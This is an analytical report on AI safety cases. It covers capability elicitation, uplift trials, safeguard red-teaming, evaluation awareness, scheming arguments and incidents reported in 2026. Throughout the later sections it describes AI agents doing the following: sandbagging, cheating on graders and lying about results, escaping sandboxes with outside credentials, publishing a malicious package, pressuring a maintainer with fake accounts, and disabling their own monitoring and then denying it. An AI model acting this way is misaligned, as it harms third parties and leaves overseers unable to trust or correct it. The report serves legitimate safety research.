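Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see a failure, but one who tries ten times has an 89% chance of seeing at least one success. Refusals cause a similar error, because a model trained to decline dangerous questions can score near zero on questions it could answer. Developers therefore also test "helpful-only" versions with less safety training. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes using one to measure how well the model could run a simulated influence campaign. A reviewer should ask what the testers tried and whether the score was still rising when they stopped, because a score that was still rising is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

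A model could also score badly on purpose, known as sandbagging, for instance because it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, looked for sandbagging in 2025 by having an AI system review the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote out during tests. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging. The review also found many cases of cheating, which is a less serious problem for an argument that a model lacks a capability, because cheating inflates the score. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading.

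These checks are decent evidence about GPT-5, but a model may not write down everything that influences its answers, and METR had to rely partly on what OpenAI told it. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

A correct finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability can become outdated after release, because someone may connect the model to a better search tool, a specialised database or software that lets it work for days without supervision. The tests would then no longer show what people can do with the model, even though its weights haven't changed. A developer making an inability argument should therefore state which tools the testers used and leave a margin for better ones.

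### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to avoid a bad proxy is to give people the model and watch what they can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

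The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. Their five tasks used a harmless virus from gene therapy and resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

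The researchers preregistered their main measure, the number of people who completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with the models did so (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), which is consistent with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to their multiplying it by about 2.6.

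The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat:

| Measure | With models | Internet only |
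|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, participants who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

People with the models also grew cells about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the AI models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main measure, but most of the results point the same way.

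The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often made errors that novices couldn't recognise. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a beginner how to handle cells. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells.

The trial is strong evidence that most novices with mid-2025 models couldn't finish this work in eight weeks, since about 95% of them failed. It is moderate evidence that the average benefit was less than about 2.6-fold. It isn't evidence that the models gave no help, because the main result is compatible with a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%. That rise is more than 100 times the 0.1 percentage points that the example limit in an earlier section allows. Completing these tasks isn't the same as making a weapon, but a trial of this size can't establish that the risk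 is that small.

The study is even weaker evidence about later models. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which are all at least a year and a half old. One of these models' main weaknesses was incorrect answers about DNA, and Hong and colleagues point to newer, specialised biology tools that make far fewer such errors. Novices have also had another year to get used to working with AI. A developer therefore can't cite the study to show that current models don't help much more, though the study doesn't show that they do.

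Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case. The participants had 156 hours in the laboratory, about a month of full-time work, and weren't allowed to study at home. A determined person could spend a year. But the trial provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so overall success in the real world could be lower.

### Running out of difficult tests

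Testers have a similar problem with software, where they can measure models much more cheaply than in a laboratory. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have done and records how long the people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the horizon on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

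METR needed the new tasks because models were completing nearly all the old ones. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). METR expanded its collection in January, but *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) already acknowledged that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks in it. An inability argument must establish the limit of what a model can do, and testers can't find that limit if the model passes every test.

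Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that if a developer added 50 tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours, having two people attempt each one would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. A frontier developer can afford that but may not have the time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model with a 27-hour horizon today would have a 32-hour successor in about a month and a 270-hour successor in a year.

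The horizons are also imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to account for tasks with few or no successful human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer can use the trend to judge when its argument will probably fail, but shouldn't put much weight on a model being slightly below a threshold.

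For a safety case, the developer also has to find the task length at which the model almost never succeeds, rather than its 50% horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 27-hour horizon will sometimes complete a 100-hour task, and an attacker who can run the model hundreds of times may need only one success. Finding the length at which the model almost never succeeds takes many more hard tasks than finding the 50% horizon.

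Models still do worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures on tasks related to AI research give some support to the claim that models can't yet replace researchers. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and somebody has to grade every answer by hand. For long software tasks with checkable answers, a developer of a leading model can no longer make a credible inability argument. METR didn't measure biology, so its results bear more on cyberattacks and automated AI research than on pathogens.

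### Anthropic's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's recent decisions show how a developer moves from an inability argument to a safeguard argument. Its safety policy sets two thresholds, described in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could do the job of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

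The change began in May 2025. A summary of Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help its safety policy was meant to prevent. Anthropic hadn't shown that Opus 4 was dangerous, but it had put the burden of proof on itself and accepted that it could no longer meet that burden by arguing that the model was incapable of giving such help.

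By 2026 Anthropic had mostly stopped making that argument for its strongest models. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview's evaluations, reports that Anthropic judged the model had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, and that many of its tests had become too easy for it. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September. Developers can still rely partly on inability for weaker models. In June, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 could give only limited help.

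For models above CB-1, Anthropic argues that people can't access the models' dangerous abilities. It sells its strongest model in two forms. Fable, for the general public, has biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions for vetted users. When Fable 5 came out in June, questions on some risky topics went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. The case for Fable 5 therefore also depended on Opus 4.8 being safe enough to answer those questions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply to use the latest version of Mythos through verification programmes. The safety case also depends on this vetting, because an attacker who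 passes it gets around the filters without having to defeat them.

Anthropic still makes an inability argument for CB-2, but with less confidence than before. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which *Claude Fable 5* reproduces, the company called its CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, it held the same judgment "with some uncertainty".

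The main evidence comes from exercises with experts. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, people worked with the model for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios, involving either rare-earth metals or viruses that infect bacteria. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), no report in any of these exercises so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and running analyses, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

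This is better evidence than a written test, because if experts with the model can't produce a workable plan, less skilled people with the same model probably can't either. But graders estimated that the experts would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without Mythos 5.2. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5, released only seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so better software might raise the scores without any change to the model.

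Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but asks what score would have put it above. Without an answer, nobody outside the company can tell how close the model came. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden improvement in advance. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the decision on Mythos 5.1, notes that the judgment depends heavily on labor-intensive tests. Anthropic is releasing models every few weeks, and expert exercises are hard to repeat that often.

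The threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a machine-written record of the change, it used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support and now concerns replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, again lists the threshold among the updated parts of its policy. The new wording is easier to test, but a model that can significantly help well-resourced attackers might well have crossed the original threshold. Reviewers comparing Anthropic's judgments over time should check which wording applied to each judgment.

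The evidence moderately supports the claim that Mythos 5.2 can't replace a top weapons specialist today. It gives little support to the same claim about the next model, or about this one with much better tools. For known weapons, Anthropic no longer claims that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, so the safety of the public release depends on the safeguards.

### Turning testers' effort into an estimate of risk

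A safeguard test usually produces a result such as "experts needed three days to get past the filters". To compare that with a risk limit, a developer has to know how much the filters would slow down a real attacker. The example safety case for misuse safeguards by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, which supplied the outline of the biological argument in the previous section, includes a calculation for this.

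Experts first estimate how many people attempt an attack each year, how long they keep trying, and how much damage a successful attack would do. They also estimate how likely an attacker without the model is to succeed after a given amount of time. They then use capability tests to estimate how likely success would be with the model and no safeguards, and how many dangerous requests an attacker would make per month. Finally, a red team paid to attack the safeguards measures how long it takes to get the model to answer those requests.

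The calculation assumes that safeguards cost an attacker time. Let Q be the number of requests an attacker makes per month without safeguards, and E(r) the total time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Progress that would take r/Q months without safeguards then takes

r/Q + E(r)

months with them. The chance of success depends only on the progress made, so an attacker who works for a year with safeguards has the same chance as one who works for a shorter time without them.

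In the previous section's worked example, one novice a year makes a serious attempt, and one in ten of these novices persists for a year while the rest stop after three months. Suppose a novice makes 20 requests per month of progress, and the red team needs an average of three days to get each one answered. Each month of progress then takes an extra 60 days to get past the safeguards, so a year of effort produces only four months of progress. If four months of work with an unrestricted model gives a 0.15% chance of success, a year of work with the safeguards in place gives the same chance.

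The next table shows what happens if the red team's estimate is wrong. As before, the invented limit allows the model to add one attack in 10,000 years, and novices who stop after three months succeed only if there are no safeguards.

| Time to get one request answered | Progress in a year | Chance of success in a year-long attempt | Risk added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4 months | 0.15% | Half the limit |
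| 1.5 days | 6 months | 0.5% | 4 times the limit |
| None (no safeguards) | 12 months | 2% | 28 times the limit |

If novices get past the safeguards twice as fast as the red team did, the added risk rises eightfold. This is because a novice's chance of success rises more than proportionally with the time spent, and because most of the small risk in the top row would exist without the model. The estimate of added risk therefore depends heavily on the quality of the red team.

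Clymer and colleagues suggest several ways to keep the red team's estimate reliable. The testers should own no shares in the company and should earn more when they succeed. They should have at least as much information, money and access as a real novice would. The developer should replace testers who lose interest, and shouldn't train the safeguards on the red team's attacks beyond its routine repairs, since the safeguards might then work only against those testers.

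The calculation also depends on six assumptions. It assumes that:

- an attack takes at least two weeks of work;
- a fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly over time;
- attempts are independent of each other;
- the model affects risk only by changing how much time an attack takes;
- attackers make the same requests, in the same order, with or without safeguards;
- attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from making more.

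Clymer and colleagues admit that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. That is harder for some assumptions than others. A published jailbreak helps many attackers at once, so their attempts aren't independent. A helpful model might also encourage more people to try. If its release doubled the number of attempts from one a year to two, the added risk in the top row of the table would rise from half the limit to twice the limit, even though the safeguards worked as well as before.

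The two-week assumption excludes fast attacks. A repair next week won't stop someone who needs one answer to break into a computer tonight. Clymer and colleagues say their approach is hard to justify where a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave such threats as an open problem. The approach suits a long biological project better than many kinds of cyberattack.

They also simulated a jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard. With their example numbers, risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer that reacts within a month would be in time. The previous section's example allowed only about six days, partly because it assumed that risk rises immediately, whereas attackers in the simulation need time to make progress. A developer that chooses its own numbers could easily justify its existing response time, so a reviewer should ask to see the calculation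 with less favourable numbers.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Its main use is to show which inputs matter. In the example above, the developer would learn more from a better red team than from a more precise estimate of the damage.

### What tests of real safeguards have found

Outside tests give good evidence that some safeguards have become harder to defeat. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the better-protected one for certain kinds of malicious requests. But the institute still finds vulnerabilities.

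A developer can't estimate risk from a factor of 40 alone, because the estimate also depends on the starting time. Multiplying ten minutes by 40 gives less than seven hours, which would hardly deter someone planning to work for a year, whereas starting from one day gives more than a month. The institute's result also applies only to the kinds of request it tested. Developers often protect biology more heavily than other subjects, so a strong result in biology doesn't show that the same model resists requests for help with fraud.

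Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for either Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. This is useful, but how much it shows depends on how hard people looked, and Anthropic was judging its own product. The jailbreaks that led to the June order against Fable 5 appeared within days of its release.

The Opus 5.5 tests also show how much depends on safeguards outside the model. When Anthropic tested the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra protections it applies in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The products' filters and monitoring may make up for this, but a developer would have to show in its safety case that they do. The case would fail if a customer could use the model without them.

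Safeguards also change after release. Strict filters block honest scientists, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic changed the model's filters to block about 85% fewer biology requests. The filters still blocked work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. The change reduced safety only slightly if nearly all of the removed blocks had been mistakes, but the size of the cut doesn't show whether they were. A red team has to attack the new filters, because its results for the old ones don't apply to them.

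Together, these tests are strong evidence that good safeguards make misuse slower and more difficult, at least for the requests testers tried. They don't show that safeguards would stop a skilled and patient attacker. A claim that the remaining risk is below a specific number has only weak support, because that risk also depends on how many people attempt an attack and how long they persist, and nobody has good data on either.

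### When anyone can download the model

Clymer and colleagues limit their safety case to models that people use through the developer's own service. The argument fails if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy.

The safety case includes the claim that the model's safeguards will stay in place. Part of the evidence is that nobody outside the company seems both willing and able to remove them, which is no longer true once the weights are public. Filters, account checks and bans run on the developer's servers, so they don't affect someone else's copy of the model. Refusal training is part of the weights, but someone with a copy can retrain the model to remove it.

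One person can also remove the safeguards for everyone else. Suppose a skilled programmer spends two months removing them and then publishes the altered model. Novices who download it spend no time getting past safeguards, so the calculation for later attackers shouldn't include the two months. In the earlier example, this raises the added risk from half the limit to 28 times the limit.

The developer also can't update copies on other people's computers or take them offline, so a promise to respond within a month is worthless. The risk continues for as long as people use the copies, rather than for the one year that the worked example covered. Theft of a private model's weights causes the same problem, so a safeguard argument for a private model also needs evidence of good security.

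A developer that wants to publish weights therefore has to argue mainly that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. This claim has to be stronger than it would be for a private model, because it must cover versions that other people retrain and tools that don't exist yet. Testers should try to remove the refusals and teach the model the missing skills, with at least as much money and expertise as a plausible attacker. If the altered model still does badly on an easy proxy for the dangerous task, that is fairly strong evidence of inability, although the safety margin will shrink as tools improve.

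Removing dangerous material from the training data could help, because people who download the weights don't get knowledge the model never had. Clymer and colleagues call its effectiveness an open question, since much dangerous knowledge also has ordinary scientific uses. Developers can also try to erase knowledge after training, which is cheaper, but researchers have shown that people can get around current methods.

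A developer could also argue that public models help society defend itself better, for example by helping programmers find and fix security flaws before attackers exploit them. The calculation can include this as a lower chance that an attack succeeds or as less damage per attack. But the developer would have to show that defenders benefit enough, and soon enough, to offset the help attackers get. That is more plausible for software, which people can repair in days, than for a new pathogen, which would require developing and distributing a vaccine.

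A developer can still make a reasonable case for publishing a model's weights if it has good evidence that the model gives novices almost no help, even after retraining. But if a developer has concluded that its model meaningfully helps people make known weapons, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.5, it can't use the safeguards on its own service to justify publishing the weights.

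## Evidence on how a model will behave in use

Filters and account checks stop people from misusing a model, but they may not help if the model does harm that nobody asked for. For example, an agent that has trouble with a task might break into another company's server to finish it. Developers call a model aligned if it reliably acts as they intend and stays within the limits they set. Once a model is capable enough to do serious damage by itself, the developer has to argue either that it won't or that other measures would stop it. The claim that it won't is probably the hardest to support in a safety case, because the model can often detect that it is being tested.

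### From tests to real use

Testers put a model in situations where it could do harm, count how often it does, and infer that it will behave similarly in use. The inference depends on four assumptions:

- The tests include the kinds of situation that lead to harm in use.
- The model does the same thing in a test as it would in an identical real situation.
- The graders recognise harmful behaviour when they see it.
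- People use the version that was tested, with similar tools and on tasks of similar length.

Volkswagen's diesels violated the second assumption, but the others can fail too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The automatic graders flagged some runs that looked honest. The model had lied about its solutions, giving numbers slightly different from the ones in its code, but peralice at first suspected a bug in the graders. A less careful tester might have changed the graders to pass those runs and reported a better result.

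### What current tests have found

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 worked in a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) that the testers had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) also describes the improvement.

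The fall from 39% is strong evidence that the newer models do better on this test. The test also seems to reflect real behavior, since Mythos 5, which attacked real systems in 2026, has a high rate on it. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to matter. Testers would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Nobody can convert the 3.1% into a yearly risk, because the testers designed the scenarios to elicit misuse, and such situations arise much less often in ordinary work. If customers ran 100 million tasks a day and one in a million presented such a situation, the model would misuse outside credentials or files about three times a day. If one in a thousand did, the number would be about 3,000 a day.

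Anthropic rated the overall risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as "low", and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. In April, Anthropic had called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". By September, it had raised the rating to "low" in its system card for Mythos 5.1, citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The newer models have a worse rating than Mythos Preview even though they score much better than Mythos 5 in the sandbox. The worse rating is reasonable because the incidents gave Anthropic less reason to trust its tests.

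### Noticing a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is or may be under test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and even if it does, its behavior may not change. A shop assistant who suspects a customer is an inspector may serve the customer as usual. Anthropic allows Claude to notice tests but wants it to behave the same way regardless.

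Let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, h₁ its rate of harmful behaviour in those runs, and h₀ its rate in the others. The testers then measure

a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₀.

As an illustration, suppose a is 96% and the measured rate is 3.1%, although the two figures come from different tests. If suspicion makes no difference, h₁ and h₀ are both 3.1%. But if the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, h₀ is 3.1%/4%, or about 78%. The test result is consistent with both, so it is very weak evidence of how often the model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

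How much test awareness matters depends on how often the model also suspects a test in real use. A model that always suspected a test might behave well everywhere, at least until it learned to tell the difference. Awareness can also make a model behave worse in tests than in real use, if it does things in what it believes is a simulation that it wouldn't do to real people. A developer therefore can't correct for awareness just by adding a safety margin in one direction.

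Anthropic's second measure comes closer to behaviour. An AI investigator examines the model's internal activity during an automated audit, and a judge scores how far awareness of being tested influenced what the model did. A score of 6 out of 10 means that the investigator could connect this awareness to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

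### Experiments that separate noticing from behaving differently

The most direct experiment is to run the same task many times, mention in a randomly chosen half of the runs that it is a test, and compare the results. In peralice's experiment, the added line was "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." It cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

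This is fairly good evidence that Fable 5.2 behaves differently in that environment when someone tells it about the test, but weak evidence about other tasks. The work took a couple of days, covered one environment in which the model was known to cheat, and used a very obvious cue. peralice calls the findings tentative. The line may also have reminded the model to behave well. A better experiment would include a third version of the prompt that reminds the model of the rules without mentioning a test. If this reduced cheating just as much, awareness of the test would not be the explanation.

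Across all the tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5, the next best model, about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a trap. peralice suspects that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and is mainly better at recognising traps. If so, most of the apparent improvement would disappear in use.

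Researchers can also change the model's internal state instead of the prompt. They find a pattern of activity that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it, and see whether behaviour changes. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic uses this method to study awareness of being tested that the model doesn't express. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that suppression made Mythos Preview behave slightly worse, and that it increased deception more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. Suppression can also damage other abilities, so researchers should compare the results with those from suppressing an unrelated pattern of similar strength.

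A developer could run such experiments before every release. If a model misbehaves in 3% of runs with a cue and 6% of runs without it, about 750 runs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This would take little compute for short tasks but much more for long ones, such as the runs in Anthropic's 2026 incidents, which took between 10 and 34 hours each.

### Safety cases about scheming

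Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. A scheming model would have a reason to behave well in tests, so test results alone can't rule it out. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) published the first plan for a safety case on the subject, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. They propose three arguments, which a developer could combine:

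| Argument | Evidence it needs | Main difficulty today |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't scheme. | Tests of whether it can understand its own situation and hide its aims | Leading models recognise many tests. |
| The model can't cause serious harm by scheming. | Tests of whether it could carry out the harm with the access it has | Companies give agents access to code and internal systems. |
| Controls would stop the model even if it tried. | Trials in which a red team has a model attack the controls | A real schemer may be more skilful than the red team's model. |

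Balesni and colleagues add that evidence of alignment could support the case. They acknowledge that developers had not confidently met many of the assumptions these arguments need.

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro used the first argument, but that argument is getting harder to make. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. A developer therefore can't rely on the model being too unskilled to scheme undetected, although the result doesn't show that the model is inclined to scheme.

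The third argument has the advantage that it works even if the developer is wrong about the model's goals. Suppose the controls catch each attempt at sabotage with probability q, and the developer takes the model offline as soon as it catches one. If attempts are independent, the model succeeds on average

(1 − q)/q

times before that happens. At 90% detection it succeeds 0.11 times, and at 50% it succeeds once. This may be acceptable for damage that people can repair. If a single success would be irreversible, 90% detection still leaves a 10% chance of disaster on the first attempt.

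Anthropic's August risk report is one of the fullest arguments of this kind published by a developer. One of its eight main claims is that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across all settings is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support this, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of the actual training, and the alignment assessment. Two of the sub-claims are that such misalignment is "unlikely", and the other two are that it is "somewhat unlikely".

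Together, these pieces of evidence could justify "very unlikely" if they were independent. Four independent pieces that each cut the odds of misalignment to a third would together cut them to 1/81 of their original value. But experience with earlier models comes partly from the same kinds of test used to assess the new one. If models recognise those tests, both pieces of evidence are weaker. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

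Much depends on this claim because Anthropic is less confident in the next line of defence. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its measures would prevent a catastrophe. Suppose "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The chance that the model is misaligned and the measures are inadequate is then 0.4%. Even if only one such model in 100 went on to cause a catastrophe, the risk would be 1 in 25,000, far above an acceptance criterion of 1 in 10 million per year. These figures are invented, but "very unlikely" would have to mean far less than 1% to meet so strict a limit.

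### Training a model not to act covertly

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a lab that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tried to reduce scheming through training (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). They taught OpenAI's o3 to read rules against covert action and reason about them before acting. As a proxy for scheming, they then measured how often the model secretly broke rules or deliberately did badly on tests.

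In 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and included more than 180 environments, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. In another experiment, the training mostly stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had given it earlier, although further red-teaming still found misbehaviour.

This is strong evidence that training can reduce covert behaviour in tests, including unfamiliar ones. It is less clear how much training reduces covert behaviour in use, because the models' written reasoning often included remarks that they might be under evaluation. Schoen and colleagues found that covert behaviour became less common when they increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. They therefore couldn't rule out that awareness caused part of the reduction seen after training.

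The experiment also can't show that training removes a goal nobody knows about, because the researchers had planted the hidden goal themselves and knew to look for it. A model that had learned to conceal its aims better could produce the same low rate as one that had abandoned them. o3 is also an old model now.

### What testing predicted, and what happened in 2026

In 2026, agents from the leading developers took harmful actions against real organisations, and these incidents provide a check on the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes one that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. Several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment that the company had relied on to contain them and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets.

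OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). One agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

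These cases show that such behaviour also happens outside artificial tests. They can't confirm or refute a failure rate such as 0.4%, because OpenAI's agents carry out a vast number of tasks.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 allows a closer comparison between prediction and outcome. In June, Anthropic reported that the model did about as well as Opus 4.8 in tests of its behaviour and better than most earlier Claude models. It also warned that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals.

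Anthropic later found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to retrieve a secret from a target computer and were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

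A separate incident occurred in July during a cybersecurity exercise at UK AISI. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

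Anthropic's pre-release audits had found the right kind of problem, but Anthropic acknowledges that they did not reveal that misalignment could be this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted targets. The first assumption, that the tests cover the situations that matter, had therefore failed.

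A safety case about scheming would not have covered these incidents either. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. The models pursued their task recklessly, so a claim that they weren't scheming could have been true even while they attacked strangers' computers.

The frequency of such behaviour also depends heavily on what one counts. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as its four incidents, which involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. UK AISI's nine runs out of 43 are about one in five, although some were less severe. Most of Anthropic's transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity, so Anthropic's rate is a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves when it has one. A developer that reports a low rate in a safety case should say how many of the runs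 gave the model a realistic chance to misbehave.

Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to conduct a cyberattack. It also found that Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Both points are reasonable for its public products but less reassuring about agents that work inside a company with fewer restrictions. The cases from OpenAI's monitoring began with routine instructions.

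### What written reasoning adds

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they act, so an investigator can search it for a plan to deceive or a remark about being tested. METR relied on this reasoning when it checked GPT-5 for sandbagging. But a model can leave things out of its reasoning or give a wrong account of why it acted.

In the Mythos 5 incidents, the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The company has since said that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said.

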